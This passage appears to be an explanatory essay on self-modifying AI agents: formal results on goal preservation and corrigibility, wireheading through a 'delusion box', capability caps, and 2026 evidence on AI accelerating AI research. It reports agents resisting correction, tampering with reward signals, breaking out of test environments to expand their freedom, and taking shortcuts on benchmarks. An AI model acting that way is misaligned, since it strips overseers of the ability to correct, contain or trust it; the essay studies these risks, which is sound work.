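Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this into mathematics. In their model, each action has two parts: a move in the world, and a choice of the utility function or policy that the agent will use from the next step on. (A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.) The agent picks the action with the highest expected value of

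u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where each u is the utility of one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The formula leaves open which utility function scores the later steps, and which policy the agent assumes will choose its actions then. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

- **Hedonistic:** it scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
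- **Ignorant:** it scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions whatever change it makes.
- **Realistic:** it scores the future with its current utility function, and takes into account that a changed policy will act differently.

Suppose an agent has 100 games of chess ahead, and its utility is the number it wins. As things stand it would win 60. It can keep its utility function or install one that counts every game as a win, after which it would move carelessly and lose them all. Leaving out the discount γ, the three agents value the options as follows:

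| Agent | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | change |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | either |
| Realistic | 60 | 0 | keep |

The general proofs use the same reasoning. A hedonistic agent can install a utility function that always gives the maximum, and no other plan can score higher. An ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will switch only to policies that do equally well by its original utility function, because switching to one that would do worse in some situation that might arise has a lower value than keeping the current one.

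Bill Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will never modify itself if it requires a strict gain to do so. Everitt and colleagues also cover ties, where the agent would neither gain nor lose by modifying itself and so might do it.

A designer who wants a permanent goal should therefore build a realistic agent, but Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent will also resist correction if its utility function is wrong. If the designer meant the function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent will have a reason to stop that learning. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers its utility in the short run.

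*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) attempts to construct goals that an agent will allow to be updated. It also aims for "recursively corrigible" goals, which in addition give the agent no reason to create other agents whose goals lack this property. The definition assumes it is known which actions would create such agents, but in practice a designer would need a way to recognize those actions. A goal can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the agent a reason to get that goal replaced. To test for this, the paper caps the value of a future in which the goal has changed at the value the same future would have if the goal were preserved. If the cap alters which actions are best, the original goal rewarded tampering.

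### Keeping the goal and losing its purpose

Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011) studies self-modifying agents modeled on AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment. It introduces the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent a very large reward for turning itself into a "simpleton" that can take only one default action from then on. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that a utility maximizer would accept, because the reward is assumed to be larger than any alternative, but would do very badly if it was mistaken about the offer.

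Suppose an agent expects 100 points if it stays as it is, 150 if it accepts a genuine offer, and nothing if it accepts a false one. It should accept only if the chance that the offer is genuine is above two in three. Its goal is the same either way, and its abilities are only a means to that goal, so the theory gives it no reason to keep them when something else serves the goal better.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider an agent that can also set its own inputs, through an imaginary device called a delusion box. They compare four agents, which seek reward, a particular goal, correct predictions, and knowledge, respectively. The first three use the box, but the knowledge-seeker mostly avoids it because inputs it wrote itself teach it nothing about the outside world. The reward-seeker starts using the box by the time the probability that the box works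 exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward the agent could get without the box. If r is 0.5, this probability is two thirds.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeker with a delusion box can get full reward as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The argument covers a simplified case with two possible versions of the code, and they present most of their results as arguments, not theorems.

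This failure can happen without any change of goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule it out, since a realistic chess agent might leave its utility function alone and alter the program that reports who won. Omohundro thought the remedy was to define the goal by what happens in the world instead of by a counter inside the machine. That is the right aim, but a program can learn what has happened only through its inputs. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by its observations, also uses the delusion box.

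### Why a cap is different from a goal

Suppose the chess agent has a cap that lets it look only three moves ahead, and removing the cap would raise its wins from 60 to 90. A realistic agent values removing the cap at 90 and keeping it at 60, so by the same calculation that made it keep its goal, it should remove the cap.

The difference is general. Write U(p) for how well a policy p does by the agent's current goal. The policies available under a cap are a subset of those available without it, so

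best U(p) without the cap ≥ best U(p) with the cap

If the agent instead adopts another goal, it will follow the policy p′ that is best for that goal, and

U(p′) ≤ best U(p)

So if removing a cap costs nothing and carries no risk, it can't make things worse by the agent's own standard, whereas a new goal can't make things better. (Omohundro's three exceptions escape the second inequality because having a particular goal, or storing it, has effects of its own.)

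A cap may still survive if it isn't holding the agent back. For example, a noughts-and-crosses program that already plays perfectly would gain nothing from removing a cap on how far it looks ahead. A cap may also survive because removing it could be risky. In a later reprint of *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro notes that a change could stop a system working or garble its description of its goals, so the system has reason to study a change closely before making it.

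The designer can also write the cap into the goal. Suppose the agent's utility is the number of games it wins, minus 1,000 for every hour of computing beyond ten. The agent can now choose policies that use more time, but none scores higher than the best policy within the limit, so it has no reason to exceed the cap. Because the agent preserves its utility function, it also preserves the penalty.

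Such a limit works only as well as it is worded. A penalty on all self-modification would also forbid harmless changes, such as making the code faster, and Everitt and colleagues say it may be hard to write a penalty that exempts only those changes. Omohundro expected a simple aversion to self-change to fail, because an agent that could still gain from better abilities would look for improvements the aversion didn't cover.

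The proof about goals also doesn't cover the programs for which caps matter, which are those that could gain from thinking better. The theorem's realistic agent already finds the best action at every step, so it has no limit on its thinking to remove.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined such programs. One of their agents may choose an action worth up to ε less than the best one. In the worst case, its loss after t steps of possible self-modification is

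the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ)

where the second term is the most that any agent could earn from that point on. If γ is 0.9, that maximum is 10. Losing all 10 from step 67 onward is worth less than 0.01 at step 1, because the agent multiplies it by 0.9⁶⁶. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore accept a change that makes it useless 66 steps later. By contrast, a perfect optimizer whose utility function is off by 0.01 at each step loses at most 0.2, however long it runs.

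Tětek and colleagues say that not every imperfect agent would fare this badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody can correct it. But if designers rely on the agent to keep its own goal, small errors of judgment can undo that goal, or a cap written into it, even though a perfect agent would have kept them.

### Caps the program cannot reach

If none of an agent's actions can change a cap, the cap holds whatever the agent's goal is. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues, against Omohundro, that a program's goals have meaning only within the search space that people defined for it. On this view, it makes no sense to suppose that a chess program would start looking for strategies outside chess, however much computing power it has.

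A limit set on purpose holds for a program whose only actions are legal moves in a game. It may not hold for a program that can edit its own code, because the edits are then part of the search space. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess agent that submits its moves as text. A fault in the interface lets that text also change the agent's utility function, so the agent has actions its designer didn't intend.

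Computing resources that other people control are the clearest example of an outside limit. If people own the computers and decide how long a program runs, the program can't give itself more time by rewriting its code. Orseau and Ring proposed a measure of intelligence for agents whose environment computes them, can modify them, and constrains them in time and space.

A program whose computing is capped loses whatever the extra computing would have achieved. But the cap limits its ability less tightly than it seems to, because the program can learn to use its allowance better. Suppose a program may make 20 checks to find a name in an alphabetical list. It can search 20 names if it reads from the top, but about a million if it checks the middle name and discards half the list each time. No method based on such comparisons can guarantee success on a list much longer than that, so the cap does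 set a limit, but one about 50,000 times higher than the first method suggested. A designer who wants to limit results must therefore set a tighter cap to allow for methods nobody has found yet, which makes the program less capable until they are found.

A fixed checker on a separate machine can instead limit which of the program's changes take effect. But it also rejects good changes, whether it requires proofs, as Fallenstein and Soares's agents do, or caps flexibility, as Wang and colleagues propose.

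Either kind of cap is secure only while the program can't change it. Tětek and colleagues count influence over human operators as an indirect form of self-modification, so a budget that people set partly on a program's advice isn't entirely outside the program's control. A cap on one program must also apply to any other programs that program creates.

Designers may need powerful systems to build good outside protections. Omohundro, in an essay published by Self-Aware Systems (2013), compares the problem to building a stone arch, which is unstable until it is complete. Builders supported the stones with a wooden form and removed it afterwards. He proposed developing autonomous systems in a similar way, with limited ones helping to build the protections that more powerful ones will need. The loss of ability from these limits is then partly temporary, though each stage has to be safe enough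 to help build the next.

### How well trained models fit the proofs

Language models are quite unlike the agents in these proofs. They have no separate utility function to keep or replace, and researchers cannot identify which weights contain a model's goal. Most self-editing systems built so far cannot change the model's weights or the tests, so their limits have held without relying on the system to preserve its goals.

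Trained models may not have one overriding goal, either. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved agents such as people have no single utility function, and that the texts used to train AI express many different human values. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that even an agent that maximizes something may have a rich and broad set of goals. Arguments that an agent would preserve itself then have to hold for such sets of goals, and it isn't enough that survival would help with many single goals.

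Having several goals doesn't remove an agent's reason to keep them, however. An agent that gives fixed weights to ten aims still has one utility function, their weighted sum, and replacing that function would usually make the agent worse at maximizing it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that rational choice is biased toward preserving an agent's basic desires even if they are chosen at random. The proofs don't apply to a system with no stable ranking, such as one that pursues different aims depending on how someone words a request. Accepting correction could also be one of the aims, and an agent that gave it enough weight would have reason to keep it.

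*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from the formal work that an agent has an incentive to modify the human process standing between it and its goal. This conclusion is too general, because the incentive depends on the design. The same paper reports that some designs remove the incentive to tamper with rewards, including one in which the agent judges the future by its current reward function. A system that has the incentive also may not act on it, because it may fail to notice what would serve its goal or may have learned habits that prevent it from doing so.

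Trained models can nevertheless behave in some of the ways Omohundro described. In August 2026 researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated agents that had broken out of their test environment during evaluations at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that many of the agents' actions served broad purposes, such as increasing their capabilities and freedom of action, rather than a specific plan to cheat on their tasks. No one had written those purposes into the task instructions. This is evidence that a trained model can seek to expand its abilities without an explicit utility function. It is much weaker evidence that such a model would protect its goals. Testing that would require observing how the model responds when people try to change them.

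## If the designer is not the limit, what is?

A program's improvement may slow down by itself even when people put no cap on it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that it would speed up instead. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

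Each machine in a series could design a better one forever without ability ever passing a fixed limit. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor 110, the next 115 and the next 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. The scores keep rising, but none reaches 120. Evidence that a system can improve itself therefore doesn't show that its gains compound, meaning that each gain speeds up later ones enough to keep growth from fading. Even compounding gains wouldn't show that there is no ceiling.

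### The bootstrap fallacy

Many researchers came to the opposite conclusion from Good. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes a popular view that it is a fallacy, the "bootstrap fallacy", to think a machine could improve itself without limit. The evidence was that half a century of learning programs, including EURISKO, had all stopped improving.

Hall accepted this record but doubted that it applied to every possible program. A simple calculator can do only the operations its maker built in, but a computer with a few basic operations and enough memory can compute anything any other computer can, a property called universality. Hall asked whether learning has a similar threshold of capability, at which a program can improve itself without limit. If it does, fifty years of failures might show only that every program so far had been below it.

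This threshold need not be the human level. People might build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might build its equal, even if neither could improve indefinitely. Hall estimated that a human-level program running 1,000 times as fast as a person could write a book in two or three hours, but even at that speed there might be ideas it could never grasp.

Hall noted, as evidence against such a threshold, that chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and that people don't improve exponentially either. A fast learner also needs a strong inductive bias, which narrows what it can learn. He pointed out in favor of a threshold that evolution is also a kind of search, and it did not stop progressing at single cells.

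Hall found the example of the scientific community most convincing. Individual scientists forget, die and cling to wrong assumptions, but a community can try many different biases until one fits. Hall saw no upper bound on what such a community can learn, and thought that people who could build one human-level machine could build a community of them. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but only with many machines at the level of research scientists, so self-improvement would take off more slowly than others feared.

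Hall's answer to the point about inductive bias is good, because a bias that limits one learner need not limit a thousand different ones. But a few centuries of science without a visible ceiling can't show that there isn't one. Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Programming was one of the first kinds of skilled work that language models did well, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a slow start.

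### A simple growth model

Let A be a system's ability on some fixed scale, and suppose that it improves itself at the rate

growth of A per year = c × Aʳ

where c is a constant and r measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. When A doubles, the system gains 2ʳ times as much per year, but the next doubling requires twice as large a gain. It therefore takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the last one. If c is such that the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

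| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 1.41 years | 2 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 0.71 years | 0.5 years | 3.3 years |

When r is below 1, growth slows but never stops. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, growth is faster than exponential, and with r at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years. No real system can do that, so the formula must fail at some point, but it may do so only after an enormous increase.

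Whether growth explodes or fades does not determine whether ability has a ceiling. With r at 0.5, growth fades, but ability still passes 1,000 times its starting level after about 74 years and keeps rising. With r at 1.5, growth is explosive, but if we multiply the growth rate by (1 − A/1,000), which puts a ceiling at 1,000, ability gets within 1% of the ceiling in less than four years and never passes it.

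### Harder ideas

Easy discoveries tend to come first, so later ones take more work. Suppose that doubling a system's ability doubles the speed of its research. If the next doubling takes three times as much work as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, and r is about 0.4. If it takes only 1.5 times as much work, it is done in three quarters of the time, and r is about 1.4.

The best-known measurement comes from computer chips. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 20 doublings, this is an increase of roughly 15% each time. If each doubling of density had also doubled the amount of research on chips, progress would have accelerated sharply even though ideas were getting harder to find. Progress didn't accelerate like this because faster chips gave the industry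 far fewer than twice as many engineers. So r depends as much on what each gain adds to the research effort as on how hard ideas are to find.

### Computing power for experiments

An AI that does research gives a laboratory more labor, but a new training method also needs testing, which takes computing power. How much this matters depends on how well labor can replace compute. Economists often write the speed of research as

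speed = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ, where p = 1 − 1/σ

Here K is compute for experiments, L is labor, both start at 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace the other. Suppose AI multiplies a laboratory's labor by 100 while its compute stays the same:

| σ | How much faster research becomes |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | about 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| close to 0 | hardly at all |

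(At σ = 1 the formula turns into the square root of K × L.)

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got two conflicting answers. When they counted all research compute, σ was about 2.6, so labor could largely replace compute. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading models, which makes each full-scale experiment take more compute, σ was close to 0, so extra labor would be nearly useless without extra compute.

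Neither figure is reliable, because the data cover only four companies and about a decade. The disagreement depends largely on whether experiments on small models are a good guide to large ones. If they are, a laboratory with clever researchers and little compute can run many small tests instead of waiting for a few big ones. Learned optimizers often fail on models much larger than those they were trained on, which suggests that small tests are sometimes a poor guide.

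A lack of data can also hold back progress. A chess program makes its own data by playing, so more compute gives it more data. A program that tests drugs has to wait for patients to respond, and more compute doesn't make them respond sooner, though it may reduce the number of trials needed. Much of the data for AI research comes from running programs, so a shortage of data there is often a shortage of compute.

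### Choosing what to work on

People may also slow the loop by keeping part of the work. Chen and colleagues cite an essay in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says AI has taken over much of the work of carrying out research, but not of deciding which problems matter. The Decoder reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and links this to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a computer task speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If people keep a tenth of the work and everything else becomes instantaneous, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

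This limit lasts only as long as people keep that tenth. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice matched the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. The choice of which project to pursue is harder to test, because it may take years to learn whether it was a good one.

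### Chollet and the environment

François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that the main bottleneck is outside the machine. A child who grows up without human contact does not become a capable adult, and most people with exceptional IQs make no exceptional discoveries. In his view, a mind's surroundings limit what it can do, and most human intelligence is stored in books, tools and institutions. On this view, improving a brain without changing its surroundings would soon bring little further benefit.

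Chollet also used science as evidence, as Hall had, but to argue the opposite. Science improves itself, since discoveries lead to instruments and methods that make further discoveries possible. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees brought up in human surroundings don't learn to do science, so brains must matter a great deal. He added that AlphaGo Zero, by playing only against itself, took days to surpass centuries of human knowledge of Go. He also thought that the history of science was weak evidence about self-improving machines, because scientists' brains had stayed the same throughout.

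The reply about brains convincingly answers the claim that better minds gain little. Go is a less convincing example, because its rules are a complete environment that a computer can run as fast as its hardware allows. Chollet's argument is stronger where feedback is scarce. DiscoRL's learning rule, for instance, improved when its designers gave it more games to practice on. A program that can build useful practice environments could loosen this limit on its own, but those environments would still have to resemble the world where it will work.

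Hall said science has no visible upper bound and Chollet said it doesn't explode, and both may be right. In the growth model, both descriptions hold whenever r is below 1 and there is no ceiling.

### What the laboratories measure

By late 2026, the leading laboratories were publishing figures on AI's share of their research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

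IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the first measure works. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, where leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated in over 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

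The index therefore measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes or how much it matters. It can rise quickly when many tasks move from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time. The raters were also copies of the system whose role they were rating.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks results as well as activity, including how much researchers use agents, what this costs compared with human labor, how researchers spend their time, how much code changes, how many experiments they run, and how capable the models are on an index called OpenAI ECI. It describes the agents' performance as uneven. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that the company says its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have four times the labor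 of its human researchers alone, and with σ at 1 and no extra compute, its research would go twice as fast. But the agents may spend many of those days on tasks that nobody would have bothered with before.

Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. That would mean eight times the progress only if each line were as useful as before.

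People still set the goals, divide up the compute and decide which models to release, but they supervise individual actions only lightly. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further checks, and that people review about 50 of them. People can also choose the pace of development. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to slow down the improvement of its models.

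### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

The most direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from an outside assessment of Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on more than eleven weeks of work at the company, including about 15 staff interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, METR estimates that the models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

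Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. "Twice as fast" also refers to points on an index, so it doesn't mean that the models become twice as able in half the time. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

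METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of 1.9 times. Readers can't check the 80% estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the evidence for substantial gains from AI doesn't depend on whether the true figure is above or below 2.

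Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra labor this acceleration would take. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes:

1. A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training and how well the training methods use it. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
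2. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If σ is 1 and the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close. The match is weaker support than it seems, because all three steps rest on rough assumptions. In the second step, for example, three to six times as much labor would be enough if σ is 2.6, but no amount would be enough if σ is close to 0. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, that is some evidence against Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate of σ.

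### Do the gains compound?

A single speed-up in progress isn't enough to determine r. Suppose ability rises 16-fold over a period in which its percentage growth per year doubles. If nothing else changed, 16ʳ⁻¹ = 2 and r is 1.25, enough for an explosion. But the laboratories also hired more people and bought more computers, and if those caused part of the speed-up, r is lower and may be below 1. The Next Web reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. Either an r above 1 or growing budgets would produce this pattern.

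Cotra says that if the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The technologist Ramez Naam disagrees. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He also claimed that there were no signs of acceleration, but he was writing six weeks before METR published its assessment, and that claim now looks wrong for Anthropic. His main estimate could still be right, because AI can double the pace of research for a while even if progress would fade unless people and compute kept increasing.

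Tests of agents working alone also suggest that the loop still depends on people. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks in AI research, each with a working baseline and up to 12 hours on one high-end processor, or the equivalent. A score of 0 matches the baseline, and 100 is the best result possible in theory. In December 2026 the best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7. No model averaged more than 6.2 on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. The agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or took shortcuts.

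Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Their results don't conflict with METR's, because AI can make people much faster even if it achieves little alone. A low score doesn't measure how far agents are from human researchers, because the scale has no human score and 100 is sometimes unreachable. The benchmark tests whether agents can make gains, but not whether those gains help the next generation of agents make more. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before the leading model, scored 24.9, but people took part in building both.

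Nobody has comparable evidence about a ceiling. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that forecast covers only one year at one company. Measurements may also stop tracking progress before the systems reach a limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. When models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores level off even if the models are still improving.
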